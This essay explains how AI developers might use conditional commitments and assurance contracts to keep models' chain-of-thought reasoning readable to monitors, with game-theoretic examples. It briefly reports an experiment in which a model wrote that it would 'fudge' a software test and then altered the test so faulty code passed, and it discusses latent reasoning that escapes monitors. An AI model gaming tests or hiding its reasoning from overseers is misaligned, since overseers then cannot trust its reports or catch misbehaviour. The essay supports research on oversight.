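# Conditional commitments to AI restrictions that take effect only when rivals also commit

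## What is a conditional commitment, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a restriction if and only if named others accept it too. Companies and states consider such promises when a restriction would benefit all of them but would disadvantage any that adopted it alone. In AI policy, the restriction could be slower development, tighter security or, as in the example that follows, a rule that AI systems keep their reasoning in a form humans can read.

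Suppose a company's best large language model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers, and the company's monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Its engineers then find a new design that could do much of the reasoning inside the network, as numbers nobody can read, and would be cheaper to run or better at hard problems. The managers would rather no developer used this design, since they would lose one of their few ways of catching a misbehaving model. But they expect a rival to use it, so if they abstain alone, they will sell a worse product and unreadable systems will still be built.

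*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, sets out this case for a policy audience. It uses the term "monitorability tax" for the performance or money a developer gives up to keep its model easy to monitor. Nobody knows how large this tax is. One of the three reports in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that he and his colleagues asked an informal sample of technical AI safety people. Their median guess was that unreadable reasoning would bring a tenfold efficiency gain by the time of human-level AI, but the guesses varied hugely. These are only guesses, but they suggest that the temptation to give up readable reasoning could be large. Some developers do seem to share the imaginary managers' mixed feelings. The Next Web reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,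 had warned against a race into unmonitorability, at a time when researchers suspected his company's GPT-6 Astra of doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

### Why no developer wants to abstain alone

Social scientists call this a collective action problem: each party makes a choice that is sensible on its own, but the combined result is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. A developer that switches to unreadable reasoning gets the benefit, while the danger falls on everybody, including rivals that held back. One developer's restraint does little to reduce that danger if the others carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, described the same problem with the pace of AI development as a whole, where a lab that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

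*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) separates failures of cooperation caused by poor information from those caused by a "commitment problem", the inability to make credible promises or threats. Its example is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The players already know everything about the game, so better communication would not help. However, if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, the other can no longer gain by defecting while its opponent cooperates, and cooperation becomes its better choice.

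How well a conditional promise works depends on whether fear or temptation drives the developers. The managers in the example are afraid, and would gladly abstain if they could be sure the others would too. The promise reassures them almost completely, because their company never has to abstain alone. A different company might prefer to be the only one that switches. For that company, the promise works only if the others would quickly stop abstaining once it switched.

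### Four kinds of promise

A developer can word a promise about readable reasoning in several ways, and the wordings part company when a rival refuses to go along.

| Kind of promise | How it might read | What follows if a rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional commitment | "We will keep our models' reasoning readable." | The developer stays bound and pays the tax alone |
| Conditional commitment | "We will do so if companies X and Y do so too." | The promise does not take effect |
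| Capability-triggered commitment | "We will do so for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon." | Nothing changes, since only the model's ability counts |
| Relaxation clause | "We do so now, but may stop if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards." | The developer may drop the restriction |

An unconditional promise is the easiest to make because a developer can bind itself without anyone else's agreement. Dafoe and colleagues note that such promises are more common where a large first mover can shift what everyone else expects. Some AI safety researchers want AI companies to make one for that reason. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that they think no company should take even a small step away from monitorable reasoning, so that a norm can form against trading it for performance. But a rival that can count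 on the promise regardless of its own actions has no new reason to follow.

Capability-triggered commitments, often called if-then commitments, are the kind AI developers know best. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave the standard account in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer will delay its deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. His worked example begins with a "tripwire", the ability to coach a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A footnote suggests a chance of more than 10 percent for someone with $50,000 and six months. Once a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where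 terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not keep the model.

Part of the appeal for Karnofsky is that people need not agree on how close the danger is. People who think models will reach the tripwire soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will happen late or never can expect little burden beyond the tests. But the "if" depends only on the developer's own model, not on what its competitors do. Karnofsky recognized that responsible companies might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. He suggested that early voluntary versions contain "escape clauses", which would let a company stop adhering once a non-adhering actor came close to building more capable models. This is an early version of a relaxation clause, which lets a developer loosen its own safeguards when a rival goes ahead without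 comparable ones.

On paper, a relaxation clause and a conditional commitment can have the same effect, restraining a developer for as long as its rivals are restrained. But a conditional commitment imposes no restriction until rivals commit, so doubt about what they are doing leaves everyone unrestricted. With a relaxation clause, the restriction applies from the start and stays in place despite such doubt until the developer decides that a rival has gone too far. The developer bears the disadvantages of restraint in the meantime. It usually also decides whether the clause applies, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

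A company can make a conditional commitment alone, or several can sign one together. Dafoe and colleagues point out that matching one-sided promises can amount to a joint agreement. The joint version often takes the form of an assurance contract, a pledge that binds nobody until a stated number of parties have signed and then binds all who signed. The required number or set of signatories is called the threshold. A holdout is a party that refuses to sign, either to stay free of the restriction or to extract concessions. If the threshold requires every major developer, one holdout can keep the pledge from taking effect.

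### Chain of thought and monitorability

The written steps in the opening example are the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. Hashim compares it to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why current models need it. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of steps that depend on one another therefore has to pass through the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but the paper considers this habit less reliable, since training could remove it.

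The reasoning text is often revealing because developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding the final answer, which puts less pressure on the earlier steps to look acceptable. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model wrote that it intended to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that faulty code would pass. OpenAI researchers say in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that reading this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

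Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. Some researchers also count the model's actions as evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Korbak and colleagues stress that a chain of thought is an incomplete record and can look harmless while the damaging part of the reasoning happens elsewhere in the network.

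They also think the property is fragile. Heavier training on outcomes could make the text drift away from legible English, and training a model to produce nice-looking reasoning could make the text a less accurate account of its reasoning. Models with new architectures could reason without needing to write at all. Researchers call reasoning in the network's internal numbers "neuralese" or latent reasoning. One design that moves towards it, recurrent depth, passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model does more reasoning without writing it down.

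Later findings mostly support the worry. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that stronger base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. They acknowledge that these are imperfect proxies, but expect monitoring to get harder as models scale. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties behind monitorability are weakening in its pre-deployment tests. However, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that latent reasoning is not necessarily less monitorable than written reasoning. It compared the two on mathematics and question answering, using tools that probe a model's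 internal states. The result depended on the task and the monitor, and such tasks are very different from monitoring an agent with something to hide.

### A weak and a strong legibility rule

A legibility rule requires an AI system's reasoning or plans to stay in a form humans can read and check. The weak version requires only that the reasoning stay readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures this by whether a human can read and follow what the model has written, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. A model could therefore satisfy the weak rule with clear prose that omits important parts of its reasoning.

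The strong version would let a system act only on plans that humans fully understand. Suppose an operator asks an AI agent to cut a data centre's electricity use, and the agent proposes four hundred interlocking changes in plain English. Anyone can read the plan, so it satisfies the weak rule. Under the strong rule, the agent would have to wait until engineers understood how the changes worked together and what else they might do. Engineers would then catch dangers they could miss in a plan that was merely readable, but the system could act only as fast as its reviewers could work and only on plans they could understand. That is a far larger sacrifice than having to write in English.

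Most existing proposals, and most of the evidence, concern the weak rule. Korbak and colleagues, for example, describe the typical monitor as an automated system that flags suspicious passages and doesn't require anyone to understand the whole plan. Their results can't be applied to the strong rule, and claims about its costs and benefits still rest mostly on argument.

### What any conditional commitment needs

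To work, a conditional commitment needs a defined restriction, an observable trigger and a reason to comply once the restriction takes effect.

The restriction has to be definite enough for two rivals to agree on whether one of them has broken it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train chains of thought to look nice, "all else equal". This is reasonable guidance, but it is too loose to hold a competitor to. Experts disagree about more exact wordings. In a forum debate, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant proposed that labs internally use only models that cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching them, whatever the architecture. Another replied that labs would then argue over ambiguous test results after paying for a model they badly wanted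 to ship. This participant preferred to add a ban on neuralese designs, which a developer can obey before training begins. The ban is easier to define, but it could forbid designs that turn out to be safe to monitor. Korbak and colleagues caution that a firm promise to preserve today's chains of thought might rule out better safety methods.

The trigger is the observable event that puts a conditional commitment into force or ends it. A public signature is easy to observe, but compliance is much harder to observe because developers design and train their models in private. The report that Astra uses recurrent depth, for example, came from an anonymous source. Regular disclosure would make compliance easier to check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, beginning with whether complex reasoning needs a chain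 of thought and whether people can read it, and pairs each with an indicator for developers to publish. A pledge could release the other signatories if one developer's indicator fell, provided they believed the figures.

Developers need a reason to comply because they will still be tempted to break the pledge after signing it. The conditional form provides one, since a developer caught breaking the pledge loses its rivals' restraint. This deters little if a breach brings an advantage within a month but takes a year to detect. Dafoe and colleagues list other commitment devices, or arrangements that compel a party to keep its promise: a reputation it would hate to lose, a contract that a court will enforce, a trusted third party with power to decide, or hardware that makes a breach impossible. AI developers have so far relied mostly on reputation, and Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises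 to hold them back from large commercial opportunities for long.

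## How does a conditional promise change the choice between two rivals?

Two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. If both accept this restriction, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one accepts it, that company gets 0, and its rival gets 4 for having the better product. For most purposes, only the order of these numbers matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

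| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not restrict** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does not know what B will do, but not restricting is one point better for A either way. If B restricts, A gets 4 by carrying on freely and 3 by restricting. If B does not restrict, A gets 1 by carrying on and 0 by restricting. Not restricting is therefore A's dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both companies end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both restricting. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and an unconditional promise from A to restrict would not solve it, because B would still get 4 by carrying on and only 3 by restricting.

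### Adding the option to sign

Now suppose that each company can also sign a binding statement: "I restrict if you sign." The next table shows only A's payoffs.

| A's choice | B signs | B refuses and does not restrict | B restricts without signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Refuse and do not restrict** | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Restrict without signing** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Signing never leaves A worse off than refusing. If B refuses, A's promise has no effect, so A gets 1 whether or not it signs. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing but only 1 by refusing, because A's refusal frees B from the restriction.

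*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the same structure with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. A flexible lawyer is never the worse choice, and if both spouses hire one, they reach a cooperative settlement.

However, signing benefits A only if B might sign too. If A is certain that B will refuse, signing and refusing both give it 1, so two companies that expect each other to refuse can go on refusing forever. Even a small drawback to signing, such as a lawyer's bill or nervous investors, would then make A prefer to refuse. The argument also assumes that both companies prefer joint restriction to none. A company that expects to win an unrestricted race might value that race at more than 3, and it would then have no reason to sign.

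### When fear is the obstacle

The choice changes if the 4 in the first table becomes a 2, perhaps because the company that goes ahead alone gains some customers but also has to live with a model it can't monitor. A now prefers to restrict if B does, for 3 rather than 2, but still prefers not to if B doesn't, for 1 rather than 0. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, and it fits the worried managers in the opening example. The only obstacle to both companies restricting is the fear of restricting alone and getting 0. With these numbers, A should restrict if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above one half.

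Talking might be enough here. Dafoe and colleagues point out that in a stag hunt, a player who announces the cooperative move and is believed has good reason to carry it out. But in this version, A would want B to restrict even if A did not plan to, since A would then get 2 rather than 1. B therefore has some reason to doubt an announcement alone. A conditional signature resolves this doubt, because a company that signs gets 3 if its rival signs and 1 if its rival refuses, but never 0. It also needs little enforcement, because once both have signed, a company that cheats drops from 3 to 2, whereas in the original game it would rise from 3 to 4.

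Which game AI developers are playing may depend on how dangerous they think the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms cannot make binding promises. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing course alone. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If the risk is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and self-interest is enough to hold both firms back. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, much as in the assurance game.

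What a conditional promise would have to do depends on the level of risk. In the middle range, it only has to convince each firm that the other will hold back. At low risk, it has to overcome a real temptation to race, and at high risk the firms may not need it. But "low" means low for the firms, which care only about their own lost profits, and the public could find the same risk intolerable. Better safety research may not stop the race either, since in the model racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

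### Promises that wait for each other

The promise above reads "I restrict if you sign". If both companies instead used the more natural wording, "I restrict if you restrict", they would keep their promises whether both restricted or neither did. Neither would ever restrict if each waited for the other to go first.

Kalai and colleagues show that careless conditions can create a worse problem than a stalemate. If one player promises to match the other's move and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both promises. In their commercial example, two shops each advertise a product at $500 and offer to undercut any competitor by $50. Each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's, which is impossible.

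One remedy is to make each promise depend on the rival's promise rather than on the rival's resulting action. Every permitted promise must state what its maker will do in response to every promise the rival could make. For example, a shop can offer to match a competitor's posted price because that price is already published. Similarly, a company can sign a conditional commitment without waiting for its rival, and once both have signed, the text determines what each must do.

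A third party can check whether both rivals have signed. Kalai and colleagues imagine an estate agent who holds several possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. An industry body or a regulator could do the same for AI developers. It wouldn't need the power to punish anyone, but both companies would have to trust its announcement that the condition holds.

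In Dafoe and colleagues' taxonomy, such a contract is multilateral because several parties must consent to it, while a promise that one party can make alone is unilateral. They suspect that most conditional commitments in society are multilateral, because a party that makes a conditional promise alone has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. One exception is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which individual US states commit to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

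Two promises can also refer directly to each other's text, which removes the need for a counter. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how this works for players who submit computer programs to choose their moves. It builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Each player submits a program that compares the two files, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise.

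In the first table, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If B submits anything else, the files don't match, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the two cooperate even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect. Comparing the files avoids the circularity because neither program has to predict what the other will do.

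Exact matching is demanding, though, because two programs that do exactly the same thing would defect against each other if their code differed by a single space. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced matching with proof. One of their programs cooperates if it can prove, from the other's code, that the other will cooperate. When two such programs meet, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes both proofs possible even though each seems to need the other.

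Companies can use only part of this approach. Two developers could sign identically worded pledges, and they would be wise to agree on the wording first. But unlike a program, which has to run as written, a company can publish a pledge and then ignore it.

### Good bargains and bad ones

For any two-player game with a finite number of moves, Kalai and colleagues also construct a set of voluntary conditional promises that can support every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile rival. They call this result a commitment folk theorem, after a similar one about games played repeatedly.

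In the first table, a company can get at least 1 whatever its rival does. The theorem therefore allows both companies to restrict and get 3, but it also allows both to refuse and get 1, along with many lopsided bargains. If a bargain requires A to restrict all the time and B only half the time, A gets 1.5 on average and B gets 3.5. A still does better by signing, because if it refuses, B stops restricting altogether and A gets only 1. A pledge can therefore be stable, voluntary and better for both companies than no pledge, even when one of them carries most of the burden.

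The theorem does not show which bargain the companies will reach. That would depend on who drafts the text and who would lose less by waiting. Kalai and colleagues concede that the parties would need a lot of coordination to settle on the same promise, but they think talking before signing would usually provide it. They present the result as a description of what is mathematically possible, and some of the promises in their proof would look strange in real life. In one, each player submits a random number, and the two numbers together determine both players' moves.

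The theorem also doesn't account for effects on people outside the game, a limitation that matters more for AI policy. When shops promise to match each other's prices, no shop gains by undercutting, so their cooperation can leave customers paying as much as a monopolist would charge. AI developers could similarly promise to delay an expensive safeguard for as long as their rivals delayed it too.

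### A simulated race between developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates whether conditional promises would spread among developers who copy whatever seems to work, which the two-player table cannot show. In the model, pairs of teams race towards a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and moves one and a half times as fast. A team that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose its winnings. Before the race, the two teams can agree to act safely, and the agreement stands only if both accept it. The simulation includes five strategies.

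| Offers to commit? | Behaviour in the race |
|---|---|
| Yes | Safe if the other team also commits, otherwise unsafe; punishes a partner that breaks the agreement |
| Yes | Safe if the other team also commits, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Yes | Always unsafe, whatever it agreed |
| No | Always safe |
| No | Always unsafe |

Punishment slows down a team that breaks its promise in later rounds. In one version, the wronged team imposes the punishment and loses some speed itself, while in another, an outside institution imposes it. Teams that openly refuse to commit face no punishment for acting unsafely. Over time, teams tend to copy the strategies that earn more, and occasionally try one at random.

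The results depend on the chance that a team which always skips precautions will suffer a disaster. At the speeds in the simulation, if that chance is below about a third, teams do best by taking the risk, and those that openly refuse to commit win out. Above about 78 percent, the danger alone makes safe conduct spread. The dilemma lies between these two levels, where teams would be better off if all were safe but would drift towards unsafe conduct without an agreement. In the lower part of this range, conditional teams that punish cheats become the most common. They don't lose out to open refusers, because they act unsafely against them too. In the upper part, teams that are always safe take over.

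Safe conduct spreads further when punishment slows the cheating team much more than the team punishing it. When it slows both equally, some teams survive by committing and then cheating. Han and colleagues compared voluntary commitment with a rule that punishes all unsafe conduct, including by teams that promised nothing. When punishment slowed the punisher little and the offender a lot, that rule also suppressed risk-taking that would have left the racers better off, and voluntary commitment avoided this. But the model counts only gains and losses to the racers. If a disaster also harmed the public, risk-taking would be the best outcome under fewer conditions, and the case for letting teams opt out would be weaker.

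Real people seem to watch their rivals in the way these strategies assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a similar race and varied the maximum risk from unsafe choices. Raising it from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, contrary to their preregistered prediction. Their later analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. There was weaker evidence that being ahead made people more cautious. Participants could not make promises, so the experiment did not test whether promises would help. The results suggest that many people already make their restraint conditional on their rival's, and that a developer that is falling behind may be the hardest to keep in a pledge.

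### What happens when the constraint has no condition

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study an unconditional constraint that rivals can see. In their model, people choose an AI agent to act for them in a prisoner's dilemma. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can also defect. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who are glad to cooperate with anyone likely to cooperate too but can't tell who that is.

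The visible constraint helps conditional cooperators at first. A person who uses a moral AI doesn't have to convince anyone of their good intentions, because the AI can't defect. With Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs, conditional cooperators must make up half the population to cooperate without AI, but with moral AI, some cooperation begins once they exceed a sixth.

Although the constraint makes cooperation possible, selfish people keep their unconstrained agents and exploit the moral ones. They earn more, and the model assumes that preferences that earn more become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards a sixth, and the use of moral AI falls towards zero.

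The outcome can change if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI because that is the only way to find a partner, but other equilibria still favour the selfish. An AI developer can't refuse to compete with its rivals, but a conditional promise gives it similar protection, because the restriction applies only if they accept it too.

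Ao and Wu also found that the moral AI was less appealing when other people could not always see which AI someone was using. A small chance of bypassing its constraint made it more appealing, because users kept most of the trust it earned them and could occasionally defect. Developers may likewise find a pledge with a few small loopholes more attractive than one with none, which is a reason to read the exceptions closely.

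### Binding promises, visible conduct and an agreed list of rivals

The argument for signing assumes that the signature is binding. Once A and B have both signed, they face the choices in the first table again, where each could get 4 by dropping the restriction while the other kept to it. With those numbers, a penalty worth more than one point would remove the temptation. Without such a penalty, signing is just another announcement, and it can help only in the assurance game, where neither company wants to cheat.

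Rivals also have to notice cheating in time. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, the pledge lasts a year, and the honest company drops the restriction as soon as it discovers a breach. The cheating company gains one point for every month its breach stays hidden and loses two for every month afterwards, so it gains overall if the breach stays hidden for more than eight months. Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

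Lastly, the companies have to agree on who the rivals are. If a third developer, C, stays outside the pledge, it could take the customers that A and B had hoped to keep by restricting together, and the payoff for each might no longer be 3. A company could also have to restrict alone if the promises name different rivals. Suppose A promises to restrict if B and C sign, while B promises to restrict if A signs. If C refuses after A and B sign, B must restrict because A signed, but A has no obligation to do the same, which leaves B with a payoff of 0. B could avoid this by making its promise depend on A's restriction taking effect, or all three could use the same text with one list of names.

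## How many rivals must sign before a pledge takes effect?

A pledge between two companies takes effect only when both sign. With more companies, the drafters have to choose a threshold number of signatories, which affects who bears the burden of the restriction and who can block it.

Suppose five developers are considering a rule that would keep their models' reasoning readable. Adopting the rule lowers a developer's own payoff by 5, but it also makes AI a little safer, which raises the payoff of all five developers, including the adopter, by 2. If *k* developers adopt the rule, each adopter gets 2*k* − 5 and each of the others gets 2*k*.

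| Number of adopters | Each adopter gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

If all five adopt the rule, each gets 5 instead of 0. But an adopter gives up 5 and gets back only 2 of the benefit it creates. Each developer therefore does better by 3 if it stays out, whatever the others do, so without a pledge nobody adopts.

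### From three signatures to five

Now suppose the developers can sign an assurance contract with a threshold of three. If exactly three sign, each gets 1. None of them wants to withdraw, because the pledge would collapse and the one who withdrew would get 0. The two outsiders get 6 each, and neither wants to join, because a fourth signer would get only 3. The threshold is therefore both the minimum number of signers the pledge needs and the maximum it will attract.

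Every developer would rather be one of the two outsiders, so all five may wait a long time for others to sign. Stubborn developers have an advantage, because if two of them convince the rest early on that they will never sign, the other three can only choose between signing for a payoff of 1 and getting nothing.

A threshold of five removes the incentive to free ride, because a developer that refuses gets 0 rather than 5. However, it also gives every developer a veto, which it could use to extract concessions. Once four have signed, each of them stands to gain 5, so the fifth could demand almost 20 from them in total. A refusal for an innocent reason, such as a change of management, would also block the pledge. If each developer independently had a 90 percent chance of signing, all five would sign only 59 percent of the time, while at least four would sign 92 percent of the time. This comparison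 somewhat understates the higher threshold's chances, since developers have more reason to sign when they know the pledge will fail without them.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates this trade-off with a town that needs a six-foot-high dike to hold back a flood. If the mayor promises to start work only once enough people have gathered to finish the dike, nobody risks wasted effort, but residents can still leave the work to their neighbours. Requiring everyone in town to help also removes that temptation, but then the town floods if even one person refuses.

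The example so far leaves out competition for customers. Suppose each outsider also takes business worth 1 from every signer. With *k* signers there are 5 − *k* outsiders, so each signer gets 2*k* − 5 − (5 − *k*), or 3*k* − 10. Each signer loses 1 if three sign and gains 2 if four sign. A threshold of three, which worked before, would now attract too few signatures to take effect. A threshold of four could still work, although the one outsider would get 12, with 8 from greater safety and 4 from business taken from the signers.

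The threshold has to keep applying after the pledge takes effect. When one of the five signatories leaves, its payoff rises from 5 to 12 if the pledge still binds the other four, but falls to 0 if its departure releases them. Drafters who want to prevent free riding therefore need a pledge that lapses when membership falls below the threshold, even though one company quitting after a bad year could then release all the others.

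### Why a worthwhile pledge can still fail

Five developers that expect refusals can fail to bring a pledge into effect, just as two can. If the threshold is five and two developers refuse, neither can put the pledge into effect by switching alone. The pledge takes effect in only one of the 27 combinations of signing and refusing in which no developer could gain by switching alone. For a similar contract among 25 people, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million such combinations.

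*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) offers a more hopeful analysis. It considers neighbours who each offer money towards a streetlight. If the offers cover the cost, the neighbours get the light. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund. In one example, the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Both could offer nothing indefinitely, since neither would pay the whole cost alone.

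Bagnoli and Lipman think sensible neighbours would escape this trap. Nobody has a reason to offer more than 0.6, so each can expect the other to offer less than that. An offer of 0.4 or less could never be enough to buy the light. Each neighbour may as well offer more than 0.4, because the refund removes the risk of paying for nothing. Once both do, either would gladly make up any shortfall. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that, among people who reason this way, a refund scheme provides the light whenever it is worth more to the group than it costs. The scheme also never charges anyone more than the light is worth to them.

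The same reasoning favours a pledge with a threshold of five. Refusing can never help a developer, so if each expects the others to realize this, all five should sign. But Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else, which they acknowledge is a very strong assumption. Neighbours who are unsure might offer too little, hoping others will cover the rest. A small drawback to signing also weakens the argument, as it did for two companies.

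Their analysis also reveals a problem with making a rule gradually stricter as more developers sign. Suppose two neighbours can buy up to two streetlights. Each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so they should buy both. But at least one of them would have to pay more than 1, and that person could cut their offer by 1 and lose only the second light, which they value at 0.7. In general, people pay their share only if a small cut in their contribution would cause them a large loss. Under a sliding scale, a developer that withdraws weakens the rule only slightly, so it has less reason to stay.

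Bagnoli and Lipman propose collecting money for one streetlight at a time and stopping as soon as a round falls short. Developers could similarly agree first on a modest legibility rule and then on a stricter one, with a separate threshold for each.

### Paying signers when the pledge fails

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract is a more direct solution. An organizer promises to pay everyone who signs if the contract fails to reach its threshold. He now also calls this payment a refund bonus.

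Suppose a pledge takes effect only if all five developers sign, and a foundation offers each developer a bonus of 0.5 for signing if the pledge fails. If the other four sign, a developer gets 5 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of the others refuses, it gets 0.5 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing is now strictly better in every case, so a developer no longer has to guess what its rivals will do.

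The foundation would have to pay at most 2, which would happen if four developers signed and one refused. If all five follow their interests, it pays nothing. The bonus can be very small, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing and the developers trust the foundation to pay.

A bonus can't remove free riding at lower thresholds. With a threshold of four, a developer that expects four others to sign still prefers to stay out and get 8, or 12 if it can take the signers' customers. Tabarrok finds that in this kind of contract, exactly as many people sign as the threshold requires. The bonus ensures that the pledge takes effect, but at least one developer still benefits without accepting the restrictions.

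A bonus also cannot persuade a developer that expects to win an open race. If the pledge would leave one of the five worse off by 3, it would refuse whenever the other four signed, and the foundation would pay out 2 for a failed pledge. Raising the bonus would not change its decision, because its own signature would bring the pledge into force and cancel the bonus. Other developers that expected this refusal could sign just to collect the bonus, so their signatures would reveal little about whether they wanted the restriction.

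Uncertainty about what people want also makes the contract less reliable. In one version, Tabarrok assumes that nobody knows how much others value the public good, and each person's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. A profit-maximizing organizer then requires about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds about half the time. A foundation that wanted only to get a pledge adopted could offer better terms. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, disputes that such contracts can raise much money when the organizer can't identify many people who all value the good above some minimum. Five well-known companies are easier to identify than thousands of residents, but a foundation would still have to judge what each company expects to gain from racing.

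Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses worked in laboratory tests he ran with two colleagues. But the participants had less at stake than a frontier developer, which might regard any plausible bonus as trivial compared with the value of winning.

A developer that expects to win needs a reward if the pledge takes effect. In the example, the other four would gain 20 between them, so they could compensate a leader that lost 3. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* similarly suggests that in a treaty between states, the country that is behind could offer concessions to the one that is ahead. The leader might not need them, because under plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of catastrophe, even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning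 could prefer the treaty.

Monitoring costs can undo such a bargain. In the two-country model of *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)*, monitoring must be intense enough to make secret progress unprofitable, but cheap enough that both countries prefer the agreement to a race. There may be no level of monitoring that meets both conditions. Even if there is one, the countries can still race because each expects the other to.

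### Counting companies, computing power or names

The simplest threshold is a head count, such as "any four of the five companies". Everyone can see when enough companies have signed. But a head count treats developers as interchangeable, which they are not. Four minor companies could bring a pledge into force without the one whose models mattered most, and they would then bear the burden of a restriction that did little good.

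A threshold based on computing power gives more weight to developers that can train the largest models. Suppose the five control 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent of the relevant computing power, and the pledge takes effect once its signers control at least 70 percent. The largest developer has a veto, because the other four together control only 60 percent. If any one of the smaller developers refused to sign, the remaining four would still control at least 75 percent, enough for the pledge to take effect.

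This rule is harder to administer. Companies can keep their capacity secret, and many rent it from cloud providers, so the drafters would have to decide whether rented capacity counts towards the owner's share or the tenant's. If an outsider built several large data centres, the signers' share could fall below 70 percent and the pledge would lapse even though no signer had left. Computing power is also only a rough guide to a developer's importance, since an efficient design can achieve more with fewer chips.

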